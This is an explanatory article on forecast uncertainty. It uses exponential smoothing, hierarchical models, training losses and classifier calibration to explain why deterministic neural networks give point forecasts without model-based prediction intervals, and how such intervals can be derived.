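# Uncertainty in deep neural network forecasts: why deterministic networks give no model-based prediction intervals, and how to obtain them

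## What is a prediction interval, and where does it come from?

A forecast is an estimate of a value that nobody has observed yet, such as next month's sales or tomorrow's river level. Most forecasts are given as a single number, called a point forecast. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the future value with a stated probability, often 80% or 95%. A shop that expects to sell 1,000 units, with a 95% interval of 960 to 1,040, can order close to 1,000. If the interval is 400 to 1,600, the same order could leave the shop with far too much or too little stock, and the point forecast alone doesn't show that risk.

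Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, describes a sales manager who wants only a single target figure. But the manager still has to decide how much stock to make, and guessing too high or too low costs money. Organisations have been slow to move away from single-figure forecasts. Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues (2026) write in *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* that these point forecasts are easy to communicate and fit the way organisations plan, but can create "an illusion of precision".

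Neural networks, in their basic form, also produce point forecasts. A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Its first layer takes a list of numbers, such as the last 24 hourly readings of electricity demand, computes weighted sums of them, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero). The next layer does the same to the results, using its own weights. A deep network has many such layers. We can write the forecast as $\hat{y} = f(x; w)$, where $x$ is the input and $w$ is the set of all the weights.

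The weights come from training. A developer collects past inputs $x_i$ with the outcomes $y_i$ that followed them, and chooses a training loss, a formula that scores how badly the network fits these pairs. For numerical forecasts the usual choice is the mean squared error:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - f(x_i; w)\bigr)^2$$

An optimisation program then adjusts the weights in small steps, each meant to lower the loss. The weights stay fixed after training, so the same input always gives the same output. Such a deterministic network returns one number, with no estimate of how far the outcome may be from it.

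Forecasters had this problem in the 1950s with exponential smoothing, a formula short enough to work by hand. Its history shows what a point forecast needs before an interval can be derived from it.

### Two intervals that people confuse

Suppose a courier firm has timed 100 deliveries. They took 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and the times follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The firm may want to know its true long-run average. The answer is a confidence interval, $30 \pm 1.96 \times 10/\sqrt{100}$, or about 28 to 32 minutes. A customer wants to know how long the next delivery will take, and that calls for a prediction interval:

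$$30 \pm 1.96 \times 10 \times \sqrt{1 + 1/100}$$

The prediction interval runs from about 10 to 50 minutes. After 10,000 deliveries, the confidence interval shrinks to 12 seconds either side of the average, while the prediction interval is still almost 20 minutes either side. More data makes the estimate of the average more precise but doesn't reduce the variation that traffic causes in delivery times.

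Chatfield distinguishes confidence intervals from prediction intervals because they are different kinds of probability statement. A confidence interval concerns a fixed but unknown quantity, whereas a prediction interval concerns a future observation, which is itself random at the time of the forecast. The more serious mistake is using an interval for the average as an interval for the next outcome, because the outcome will fall outside it most of the time.

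### From a method to a model

Chatfield also distinguishes between a forecasting method and a model. A method is a rule for computing a point forecast from past data. It may be based on a model, which is a mathematical description of how the data arise. A model is stochastic if it includes random terms with stated distributions, and it can then generate outcomes that might have happened as well as those that did.

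Exponential smoothing began as a method. Gardner (2005), in *Exponential smoothing*, traces it to Robert Brown, an analyst for the US Navy, who in 1944 needed to track submarines with a mechanical computing device. In the 1950s Brown turned the idea to forecasting demand for spare parts, and the Navy's inventory systems adopted it because it required less data storage than moving averages. The simplest version keeps one running figure, the level $\ell_t$, and updates it after each observation $y_t$:

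$$\hat{y}_{t+1|t} = \ell_t, \qquad \ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}$$

The smoothing parameter $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the newest observation gets. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an old level of 200 and a new observation of 220, the new level is 210. The forecast for every future period is then 210, whether forecasts for the series are usually off by 2 units or by 80.

The textbook of Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos gets from here to an interval in a few lines, in the chapter section OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing*. Write $e_t = y_t - \ell_{t-1}$ for the residual, the gap between an observation and the value fitted for it. The updating rule then becomes $\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \alpha e_t$, which is the same arithmetic in another order. The new ingredient is an assumption: the gaps are independent draws from a normal distribution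 with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. With $\varepsilon_t$ as the name for these random draws, the method has become a model:

$$y_t = \ell_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \alpha\,\varepsilon_t$$

The error term $\varepsilon_t$ is the unpredictable part of each observation, and a fraction $\alpha$ of it stays in the level permanently.

The interval now follows by substitution. Standing at time $T$ and looking $h$ steps ahead,

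$$y_{T+h} = \ell_T + \alpha\,(\varepsilon_{T+1} + \dots + \varepsilon_{T+h-1}) + \varepsilon_{T+h}$$

The first term is the point forecast. The others are independent, so their variances add:

$$\sigma_h^2 = \sigma^2\,\bigl[1 + (h-1)\,\alpha^2\bigr]$$

A 95% interval is the point forecast plus or minus $1.96\,\sigma_h$, where 1.96 is the number of standard deviations that encloses the middle 95% of a normal distribution. With an error standard deviation of 10 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the variance one step ahead is 100 and the interval is ±19.6, or about 190 to 230 for the forecast of 210. Five steps ahead, the variance is $100 \times (1 + 4 \times 0.25) = 200$, the standard deviation is 14.1, and the interval widens to ±27.7.

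The interval's width also depends on the model. One popular shortcut multiplies the one-step variance by $h$, which would give ±43.8 at five steps. Chatfield warns against this shortcut because it is correct only for a random walk, the special case $\alpha = 1$ in which each observation equals the last one plus an error.

Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues (2001), in *Prediction Intervals for Exponential Smoothing State Space Models*, derived exact variances for fifteen models that underlie nine smoothing methods, but a few other models have no known formula. *Forecasting with ETS models* explains that software uses simulation for these. It draws a random error for the next period, updates the level, and repeats this until the horizon, which produces a sample path, or one possible future. After several thousand paths, the 95% interval at each step is the range that holds the middle 95% of the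 simulated values. A deterministic network can't be simulated this way because it has no error distribution to draw from.

### Same forecast, different interval

A forecaster could have attached the error differently. In the multiplicative version of the model the error is a proportion of the level:

$$y_t = \ell_{t-1}(1 + \varepsilon_t), \qquad \ell_t = \ell_{t-1}(1 + \alpha\,\varepsilon_t)$$

With the same $\alpha$ and the same starting level, both versions give identical point forecasts, but their intervals differ once the level changes. If the proportional error has a standard deviation of 5%, the standard deviation is 10 units at a level of 200, and the one-step interval is ±19.6, as before. If the series climbs to 400, the interval is still ±19.6 under the additive model but widens to ±39.2 under the multiplicative model.

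Gardner notes that in practice the two versions seldom end up with the same fitted $\alpha$, because fitting the first usually means minimising squared errors and fitting the second means minimising squared relative errors. Even so, a list of point forecasts, however accurate, does not determine an interval, because more than one error model can be consistent with the same list.

Statisticians took a long time to supply these models for the whole family of smoothing methods. John Muth showed in 1960 that the simplest method is optimal for a model with two separate error terms, so intervals for that case were available early. Nobody found such a model for the versions with multiplicative seasonality, where the seasonal swing grows with the series. According to Gardner, many people in the mid-1980s still dismissed exponential smoothing as ad hoc or as a special case of another model class.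 In 1997, Keith Ord, Anne Koehler and Ralph Snyder gave a general answer that uses a single error term. A 2002 paper by Hyndman and others extended it to most of the family, and Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues collected the results in their 2008 book, *Forecasting with Exponential Smoothing*.

Gardner reports that F. R. Johnston objected in 2000 that the single-error version of simple smoothing was only an estimation procedure, not a model. Snyder and colleagues replied that the one-error and two-error versions are both special cases of a broader model. Writing $\varepsilon_t$ into an equation does not make the equation's assumptions true. Chatfield would use the variance formula for simple smoothing even without a formally identified model, but only if the one-step errors show no obvious correlation over time and the data have no trend or other feature that the method ignores.

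### What the error term leaves out

The interval of ±19.6 treats $\alpha$, $\sigma$ and the equations themselves as known. In Hyndsight's *Prediction intervals too narrow*, a post from the blog he runs, Hyndman counts at least four sources of uncertainty in a time series forecast:

1. the random error term
2. the estimates of the parameters
3. the choice of model for the past data
4. whether the process behind the past data will continue into the future

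Prediction intervals from time series models generally account for only the first source of uncertainty, which is one reason they tend to contain a smaller share of outcomes than their stated coverage.

The second source is often small but grows with the horizon. Hyndman's example is a random walk with drift, $y_t = y_{t-1} + c + \varepsilon_t$, where the drift $c$ is estimated from the data. Any error in $c$ is added to the forecast at every step. With 50 observations, allowing for this error widens the interval by about 1% at one step and by about 35% at forty steps.

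The third source can be much larger than the others. Chatfield describes a study by David Draper of ten econometric models that forecast the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. The models disagreed widely, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Draper attributed only about 20% of the total predictive variance to uncertainty about the future given the chosen model, which is normally the only part analysts report. A wrong model can also make the interval too wide. R-bloggers' *How confident are you?* (2019) explains that omitting a real seasonal pattern does this by inflating the error variance, whereas including a trend that does not exist makes the variance too small.

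No formula covers the fourth source. A model fitted to oil prices before the 1973 crisis had no error term for the crisis.

Machine learning researchers divide the same uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty, or data noise, is randomness in the outcome itself, which would remain even if a forecaster knew the best possible model. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about the process that generates the outcome. *JUCAL* (2026) distinguishes them by whether more training data of the same kind would help, which should reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Weight uncertainty is doubt about which network weights are right, given limited data. It corresponds to Hyndman's second source and is only part of epistemic uncertainty, since a network may also have the wrong structure or inputs.

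For a numerical forecast the two add up neatly. If several sets of weights $w$ are plausible, and $\sigma_w^2(x)$ is the noise variance that goes with each, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\mathrm{E}_w\bigl[\sigma_w^2(x)\bigr]}_{\text{data noise}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_w\bigl[f(x; w)\bigr]}_{\text{weight uncertainty}}$$

Suppose three equally plausible networks forecast 90, 100 and 110, each with a noise standard deviation of 10. The noise contributes 100 to the variance and the spread of the forecasts contributes 67, so the total standard deviation is 12.9. An interval based only on the spread would leave out the noise, which is the larger part of the variance.

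The two are less distinct than the equation suggests. Data noise depends on what the forecaster measures, as *JUCAL* acknowledges. For example, delivery times look less random once the input includes the weather. *It's all in your head* (2026) goes further and treats every probability as a degree of belief, whatever the cause of the uncertainty.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure the epistemic part. *Position* (2025) considers a case with only two candidate models left, each certain of a different outcome. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between models, but close to zero if it means the number of candidate models left. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) objects that the literature uses "aleatoric" and "epistemic" each for several distinct quantities. Data noise and weight uncertainty, in the narrow senses above, avoid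 most of these problems because each refers to a specific term in a specific model.

### How to judge an interval

The basic check on an interval is its coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside it, measured on data not used for fitting. Out of 1,000 such outcomes, about 950 should fall inside their 95% intervals. Calibration applies the same idea to every stated probability, so events given a 30% chance should happen about 30% of the time.

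Prediction intervals should be judged on width as well as coverage, because a forecaster could achieve 95% coverage by giving an absurdly wide interval on 95 days out of 100 and an absurdly narrow one on the other five. Between two sets of intervals with the right coverage, the narrower is more useful. Coverage can also be right overall but wrong in particular periods. For example, intervals that contain 99% of outcomes in five ordinary weeks out of six, and 75% in the busy sixth, still cover 95% overall.

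The stated coverage also applies to only one date at a time. Chatfield points out that if a company issues a 95% interval for each month of the coming year, the chance that at least one month falls outside its interval is far above 5%. If misses are independent, the chance is 46%. Answering a question about the whole year requires sample paths, which capture the dependence between months.

To compare whole predictive distributions, forecasters often use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which *Proper Scoring Rules*, a blog article on energy markets, credits to James Matheson and Robert Winkler in 1976. Let $F(x)$ be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $x$, and let $y$ be the outcome that occurs. Then

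$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\bigr)^2\,dx$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}$ equals 1 when $x$ is at or above the outcome and 0 below it. Lower is better, and the score is in the units of the outcome.

In this formula, a point forecast is a distribution that puts all its probability on one value $m$, so its $F$ jumps from 0 to 1 at $m$. The two functions inside the bracket then differ by exactly 1 between $m$ and $y$ and agree everywhere else, so the CRPS is the absolute error, $|y - m|$. If the outcome is 107, a point forecast of 100 scores 7, while a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10 scores 4.2. If the outcome had been exactly 100, the point forecast would have scored better, with 0 against 2.3.

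Over many outcomes the honest distribution comes out ahead. Suppose outcomes really do follow a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and four forecasters all get the mean right but state different standard deviations:

| Stated standard deviation | 95% interval | Coverage | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (point forecast) | 100 only | 0% | 7.98 |
| 5 | 100 ± 9.8 | 67% | 6.10 |
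| 10 (true value) | 100 ± 19.6 | 95% | 5.64 |
| 20 | 100 ± 39.2 | over 99.9% | 6.56 |

The true value gets the best average score. This illustrates that the CRPS is a proper score, meaning that forecasters expect to score best by stating what they believe. *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (2017) stresses that such scores are for comparing forecasts with one another. In the table, for example, 6.10 means little without 5.64 to compare it with. The CRPS also penalizes a wrong width fairly lightly. Halving the standard deviation worsened the score by only 8%, yet a third of the outcomes fell outside intervals meant to contain 95% of them.

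## Why does a deterministic network produce no interval?

Statisticians have long stacked probability distributions into deep hierarchical models, often for data that vary over space and time, such as sea temperatures. In *Comparison of Deep Neural Networks and Deep Hierarchical Models for Spatio-Temporal Data*, Wikle (2019) found that these models share most of their practical problems with deep networks. Both have a very large number of parameters, need a lot of training data and take a lot of computing to fit. But the hierarchical models include error terms, which the networks usually lack. Wikle concluded that these networks have "no clear mechanism to produce model-based estimates of uncertainty" in their predictions.

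### Two ways to stack a model

A hierarchical model splits a hard problem into distributions that a statistician can specify one at a time. Wikle uses three levels. In this notation, square brackets stand for a probability distribution and the vertical bar means "given":

- Data model: [data | process, data parameters]
- Process model: [process | process parameters]
- Parameter model: [data and process parameters]

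The process is the real quantity of interest, such as sea surface temperature, and the data are imperfect measurements of it. Multiplying the three distributions gives the joint distribution of all the quantities in the problem. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of the unobserved quantities given the observed ones.

Take two weather stations, A and B, in the same valley, where the average temperature is 15 degrees. On any day the whole valley is warmer or colder than average by an amount $\alpha$, with a standard deviation of 4 degrees. Each station's reading also has its own error, with a standard deviation of 3:

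$$z_A = 15 + \alpha + \varepsilon_A, \qquad z_B = 15 + \alpha + \varepsilon_B, \qquad \alpha \sim N(0, 4^2), \quad \varepsilon \sim N(0, 3^2)$$

The distribution of $\alpha$ is the process model, and the two equations are the data model. A full hierarchical model would also give distributions to the parameters 15, 4 and 3, but here they are fixed. Each reading has a variance of $16 + 9 = 25$. The two readings share $\alpha$, so their covariance is 16 and their correlation is 0.64. Wikle recommends building dependence through shared random terms because a realistic covariance for a complicated process is hard to write down directly.

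Now suppose A reads 20 degrees and B has not reported yet. The joint distribution gives B's reading a mean of $15 + 0.64 \times 5 = 18.2$ and a variance of $25 \times (1 - 0.64^2) = 14.8$. The 95% interval is 18.2 ± 7.5, or about 10.7 to 25.7 degrees.

A joint distribution can also provide information that a list of intervals can't. Wikle describes a 2014 study by William Leeds and colleagues, who used a hierarchical model to fill in parts of the Gulf of Alaska that clouds had hidden in satellite images of ocean colour, an indicator of plankton growth. The model predicted a large eddy under the clouds, and its uncertainty estimates suggested that the eddy's exact position was more uncertain than its existence.

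A deep network replaces each distribution with a function. Wikle's example has two hidden layers:

$$y_1 = g(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad y_2 = g(W_2 y_1 + b_2), \qquad z = V y_2$$

Here $g$ is the nonlinear function from the previous section, and the matrices $W_1$, $W_2$ and $V$ and the constants $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the weights. Substituting each equation into the next gives a single nested function, $z = f(x; w)$. Each layer maps numbers to numbers and adds no random term.

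A deterministic network trained on many years of paired readings to predict B from A would return about 18.2 for an input of 20. That is the average reading at B on days when A reads 20, which is the forecast that minimises squared error.

| | Deep hierarchical model | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Each level | a conditional distribution | a function |
| How the levels combine | multiplication | nesting |
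| Output for one input | a distribution | a value |
| Forecast for B when A reads 20 | 18.2, with a 95% interval of 10.7 to 25.7 | 18.2 |

### A distribution with no width

Suppose someone took the network literally, as a complete description of how B's readings arise. Then B would have to read exactly 18.2 whenever A reads 20. The predictive distribution would put all its probability on that value, which makes it a point mass, or degenerate distribution:

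$$P(y \le c \mid x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge f(x; w) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A 95% interval runs from the 2.5% point to the 97.5% point of the predictive distribution. Both points are 18.2 here, so the interval has zero width and will almost never contain the outcome. Simulation gives the same result, since every sample path is identical.

The R forecasting package fable includes a neural network model that by default simulates 5,000 futures with random errors added. If users turn the simulation off, the package returns a degenerate distribution at the forecast mean, and according to the documentation, "forecast uncertainty cannot be estimated for this model".

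Another R package, nnfor, had no intervals at the time a user asked about them on a mailing list. Kourentzes replied in *Confidence Intervals with mlp forecasts* that the package assumes neither a generative model nor a particular error distribution. In *Neural network models*, a section of their textbook, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos similarly explain that intervals are not straightforward to derive because neural networks are not based on a well-defined stochastic model.

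### Randomness in the training

Randomness in training affects which network is produced, but it does not add an error term to the model. The optimisation program starts from random weights and works through the training data in small random batches, so different random choices lead to different networks. In experiments on image classifiers, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found that two runs with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices) disagreed on about 8.5% of predictions. With all the seeds fixed, every run produced the same network.

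The seeds therefore determine which deterministic network comes out of training, but they add no randomness to its forecasts.

The spread of predictions across many trained networks measures how much the networks differ, not how much the outcomes vary, so it is not a prediction interval. Suppose the courier firm from the previous section fits the simplest possible "network", a single constant, to its delivery times. The squared error has one minimum, at the average of 30 minutes, so every run that reaches it predicts 30, wherever it started. The spread across runs is zero, although delivery times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes.

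In *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021) call this spread procedural variability. They distinguish it from data variability, which comes from having one training sample rather than another, and from noise in the outcomes. Averaging the forecasts of $m$ networks trained independently on the same data divides the procedural part of the variance by $m$. With enough networks, that part almost disappears, but the noise in the outcomes is unchanged. Huang and colleagues have since replaced the paper with a version that drops some assumptions, but this result requires only that the runs are independent.

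Procedural variability is still worth measuring because it shows how repeatable training is. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 0.008 in the final loss of a 300-million-parameter language model when both the starting weights and the order of the data varied. Varying only one of the two gave a standard deviation almost as large. A forecaster can't turn a figure like this into a range for next month's sales.

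In a reservoir network, some of the randomness stays in the finished model. The usual kind is the echo state network, which processes a sequence one step at a time:

$$y_t = g(W y_{t-1} + U x_t), \qquad z_t = V y_t$$

The developer fills $W$ and $U$ with random numbers and keeps them fixed, so training adjusts only $V$. Wikle calls this a stochastic transformation of the inputs "but not a formal stochastic model". The developer chooses the distribution of $W$ and $U$ to make the network work well, not to describe how outcomes vary. The same random numbers could serve for a perfectly predictable series and for one that is mostly noise. To get intervals from an echo state network, Wikle and Patrick McDermott redrew the random weights many times and added an explicit error term to the output equation.

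### The error model in the training loss

One objection to Wikle's argument is that the network already has an error model, implied by its training loss. Berzal (2025), in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*, describes choosing a training loss as "equivalent to assuming a specific probability distribution" for the outcomes. For squared error, that distribution is normal.

To see why, add an error term to the network, $y_i = f(x_i; w) + \varepsilon_i$, and assume that the errors are independent and normal with mean 0 and a constant variance $\sigma^2$. The probability density of one outcome is then

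$$p(y_i \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \exp\left(-\frac{(y_i - f(x_i; w))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The likelihood is the density of all $n$ outcomes together, which is the product of these terms. Maximum likelihood means choosing the $w$ and $\sigma$ that make it as large as possible, or equivalently that make its negative logarithm as small as possible:

$$-\log p = \frac{n}{2}\left[\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{L(w)}{\sigma^2}\right]$$

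Here $L(w)$ is the mean squared error. It appears because the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the squared errors in the exponents add up to $n\,L(w)$. The weights appear only in $L(w)$, so the best weights minimise the squared error whatever the value of $\sigma$, and ordinary training never has to estimate $\sigma$. An EPFL course page checks the equivalence by fitting a straight line to 60 simulated points, once by least squares and once by maximum likelihood with $\sigma$ as an extra unknown.

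The missing $\sigma$ is easy to recover. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero gives $\hat\sigma^2 = L(\hat w)$, where $\hat w$ are the trained weights. The estimated error variance is simply the final training loss, and the 95% interval is

$$f(x; \hat w) \pm 1.96\sqrt{L(\hat w)}$$

This works for the weather stations. With plenty of data, the training loss settles at 14.8, which is the variance of B's reading given A's. The interval is therefore 18.2 ± 7.5, the same as the hierarchical model's.

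Statisticians were writing neural networks with an error term long before Wikle's paper. In *Statistical Methods for Modelling Neural Networks*, Medeiros and Teräsvirta (2001) start from a small network with a normal error term and note that maximum likelihood is then equivalent to nonlinear least squares. A neural network can therefore include an error term, but a developer who minimised squared error may not have adopted a believable one by doing so.

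### Does the implied model hold?

Berzal's "equivalent" is too strong. Assuming normal errors with constant variance leads to squared error, but a developer can use squared error without making that assumption. Berzal's paper includes a proof that the conditional mean minimizes expected squared error, whatever the distribution of the outcomes. Consider a wind farm that produces either 0 or 100 megawatts, with equal probability. The best forecast under squared error is 50, and the training loss is 2,500. Treating that loss as the variance of a normal distribution gives a standard deviation of 50 and a 95% interval of −48 to 148 megawatts. The training was sound, but the interval includes impossible values and is centred on an output that the farm never produces.

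Constant variance is often the first assumption to fail. Suppose the forecast error at station B has a standard deviation of 2 degrees in calm weather and 5 degrees in storms, and the two are equally common. The training loss is the average of the two variances, 14.5, so the 95% interval is ±7.5 degrees every day. That interval contains over 99.9% of calm outcomes but only about 86% of stormy ones, which people probably care about most.

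Transforming the data can sometimes make the error variance roughly constant. Medeiros and Teräsvirta applied a square-root transformation to yearly sunspot counts from 1700 to 1979 before fitting their network, and found no evidence that the variance of the residuals depended on the size of recent errors. The residuals had a standard deviation of 1.89 on the transformed scale. If the errors are normal, this gives a 95% interval of about 16 to 61 sunspots around a forecast of 35, and about 83 to 164 around a forecast of 120. But a test rejected normality with a p-value of about 0.0000002.

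The interval also leaves out any error in the trained weights. The courier firm's prediction interval included a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 1/100}$ to allow for error in the estimated average, but the corresponding correction for a network is much harder to derive. The standard theory requires a single best set of weights, and a network has many. Swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, leaves every forecast unchanged, so a layer of ten units has over 3.6 million equivalent arrangements. Medeiros and Teräsvirta avoided this problem by imposing an order on the units and adding them one at a time, each only if a statistical test supported it. They warn that their standard errors still understate the uncertainty in the weights, because the calculation ignores the earlier choice of inputs and units.

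A network with enough weights can fit every training point exactly, in which case $L(\hat w) = 0$ and the interval again has zero width.

So far the interval covers only one step ahead. A forecaster can look further by feeding each forecast back in as the next input, but errors then pass through the nonlinear function, so they no longer simply add up as they did in exponential smoothing. For example, if a network has a single unit, $f(y) = \max(0, y - 100)$, the error standard deviation is 10 and the latest observation is 200, the forecast for the next step is 100. Feeding 100 back in gives 0 for the step after that, but the true mean is 4.0 because only errors that raise the first outcome above 100 carry over to the second. The distribution of the second outcome is also no longer normal. Beyond two steps, Medeiros and Teräsvirta recommend simulation because the exact calculation becomes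 tedious. Their simulated distributions for sunspots were strongly skewed in the low years, and the one for 1992 had two peaks.

Many current networks avoid this recursion by producing all future steps at once, which is called direct forecasting. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Deep Time-Series Forecasting in 10 Years* that this approach is still prevalent. Training these networks with squared error amounts to assuming that the errors at different future steps are independent and have equal variances. *Quadratic Direct Forecast for Training Multi-Step Time-Series Forecast Models* (2025) found that neither assumption held on an electricity dataset with a 96-step horizon. After allowing for the input history, more than 61% of the partial correlations between future steps were above 0.1, and the variances differed considerably from step to step.

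Correlated errors matter most when a forecast combines several steps. Suppose a utility forecasts demand for each of the next 24 hours, with an error standard deviation of 10 megawatts in each hour. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the error in the day's total is 49 megawatt-hours. If every pair of hours has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is 173 megawatt-hours, so the interval for the total should be about three and a half times as wide. The interval for any single hour is the same in both cases, so checking the hours one by one would not reveal that independence was wrongly assumed.

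The wrong assumption also affects training. With correlated steps, the correct likelihood weights the errors by the inverse of their covariance matrix. *Time-o1* (2025) derives the gap between this and plain squared error, which disappears when the steps are uncorrelated. For two steps with unit variances and a correlation of 0.8, missing both by 1 in the same direction gives a loss of 1.1 under the correct weighting, and missing them by 1 in opposite directions gives a loss of 10. Squared error gives 2 in both cases. In practice the damage to point forecasts seems to be small, so an error model that is much too crude for an interval can evidently still be good enough for training a network. In the *Quadratic Direct Forecast* experiments, learning the weighting from data gave a squared error of 0.371 on one benchmark, against 0.376 for the best competing model.

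### What survives of Wikle's claim

The objection refutes the strongest reading of Wikle's argument, that a deterministic network can never yield a model-based interval, because anyone who has the final training loss can easily compute one. But that interval comes from an error model that the forecaster has to add to the network, and the use of squared error is no evidence that the error model is right. The trained network, which is often all that a user receives, still gives only a point forecast. In *Statistical Deep Learning for Spatial and Spatio-Temporal Data*, Wikle and Zammit-Mangion (2022) make the more careful claim that traditional deep models "do not directly provide" model-based estimates of error, and they mean specific errors, such as those from gaps in satellite coverage and noise in the measurements. The average squared error is a single number, so it can't separate these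 sources or show where they are worst.

Wikle also concedes that an interval isn't always worth the effort. Sometimes people simply need a prediction or a classification, he writes, and the uncertainty is "secondary at best", although statisticians like to think it is always fundamental. Deep hierarchical models take more work to build than networks, because a statistician usually has to program each one from scratch, whereas a developer can assemble a network from standard software. A point forecast is enough if people would make the same decision with an interval of ±2 as with one of ±20.

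## Do a classifier's probabilities escape the problem?

A classifier assigns an input to one of several categories, such as "dry", "rain" or "snow" for tomorrow's weather. Its outputs are probabilities that add up to one, and they seem to provide the uncertainty estimate that a numerical network lacks. Wikle applied the complaint about missing uncertainty estimates to classifications as well as numerical predictions. For classifications, the complaint is about half right. Training gives a classifier an error model for the outcome, but that model covers only one source of uncertainty, and the fitted probabilities are often too high or too low.

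### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier computes a score $z_k$ for each of $K$ categories, and a score can be any number. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the scores for dry, rain and snow are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged.

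The usual training loss is the cross-entropy. It takes the probability that the network gave to the category that occurred, and averages the negative logarithm over the training data:

$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}(x_i; w)$$

With the probabilities above, a dry day adds a loss of 0.41 and a snowy day adds 2.41.

Minimising the cross-entropy is maximum likelihood estimation with a categorical distribution, which describes one draw from a fixed list of categories, like a roll of a loaded die. If the outcomes are independent draws with the network's probabilities, the likelihood is the product of the terms $p_{y_i}(x_i; w)$. Its negative logarithm, divided by $n$, is the cross-entropy $L(w)$.

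Squared error corresponds to a normal likelihood too, but training with it never estimates $\sigma$. A categorical distribution has no separate $\sigma$ to estimate, because its probabilities determine how uncertain the outcome is. Its shape can't be wrong either, since every distribution over three categories is a categorical distribution. For the wind farm that produces either 0 or 100 megawatts, a two-category classifier could correctly give each output a probability of 0.5.

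*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the standard result that expected cross-entropy is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Suppose the same weather map appears 100 times in the training data, followed by rain 70 times and a dry day 30 times. If the network gives rain a probability $p$, these days contribute $-70\log p - 30\log(1-p)$ to the total loss. This contribution is lowest when $70/p = 30/(1-p)$, which gives $p = 0.7$, the observed frequency. This is how a classifier captures data noise, including label noise (errors and disagreements in the categories people assigned to the training examples).

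But a classifier can learn only the noise that the dataset records. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the usual methods for correcting a classifier's probabilities assume one right label per input. Suppose 70 of 100 doctors would call a type of scan benign, but the dataset records only the majority verdict. Training then pushes the probability of "benign" towards 1, and the network looks well calibrated against the recorded labels.

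### Forest fires with known odds

It is hard to check with real data whether a network has learned the true probabilities, because each situation usually occurs only once. Kumar, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Has the Deep Neural Network Learned the Stochastic Process?*, avoided this problem by simulating forest fires. In the simulation, heat spreads between neighbouring cells on a 64 × 64 grid, and a cell that gets hot enough catches fire with a fixed probability. The fire is deterministic when this probability is 100%, and the most random fires in the main experiments used 80%.

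For each setting, they simulated 1,000 fires from random starting conditions, using 700 for training and 300 for testing. The network received the first 10 steps of a fire as input and predicted each cell's probability of burning at each of the next 50 steps. They trained it with binary cross-entropy. To find the true frequencies, they also simulated 1,000 fires from identical starting conditions and counted how often each cell burned.

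The network's average forecasts correlated strongly with these frequencies. For deterministic fires, nearly all its forecasts were close to 0 or 1. At 80% ignition, they covered the whole range from 0 to 1, and the forecast looked blurred and often failed to match the actual fire. No amount of training could fix this, because the fire's path depended on chance events after the forecast.

Scores that compare the forecast with the one observed fire got worse at longer horizons, even for a network trained on the right kind of fire. That network's probabilities stayed close to the observed frequencies, but those of a network trained on less random fires did not. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend using this agreement, called calibration, to test whether a network has learned the random process. They acknowledge that good calibration is necessary but not sufficient. For example, a forecaster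 who gave every cell the overall burn rate would pass the test without knowing where the fire was.

The evidence from real fires is weaker. On records of US wildfires, an existing network identified only about 31% of the cells that burned the next day, yet its average calibration gap was 0.012. Since few cells burn on any day, a forecast close to zero almost everywhere would also have a small gap.

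Even perfect probabilities for each cell don't give a full predictive distribution for the fire. Two neighbouring cells that each have a 50% chance of burning might almost always burn together, or burn independently, and the forecast map would be the same. Sampling each cell separately from the map would give scattered burnt cells instead of a fire front, so the map can't be used to generate sample paths.

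### What one set of weights leaves out

A classifier also calculates its softmax probabilities as if the trained weights were correct. Suppose an unusual weather map appears three times in the training data, followed by rain each time. If the network is flexible enough to fit this map separately, maximum likelihood pushes the probability of rain towards 1, just as it would if the map had appeared 3,000 times, always followed by rain. A forecaster who initially considered every rain probability equally likely would say 80% in the first case and 99.97% in the second. A single softmax output doesn't reflect the greater uncertainty in the first case, which is a form of weight uncertainty. Bayesian networks and ensembles are meant to account for it by averaging the outputs from many sets of weights.

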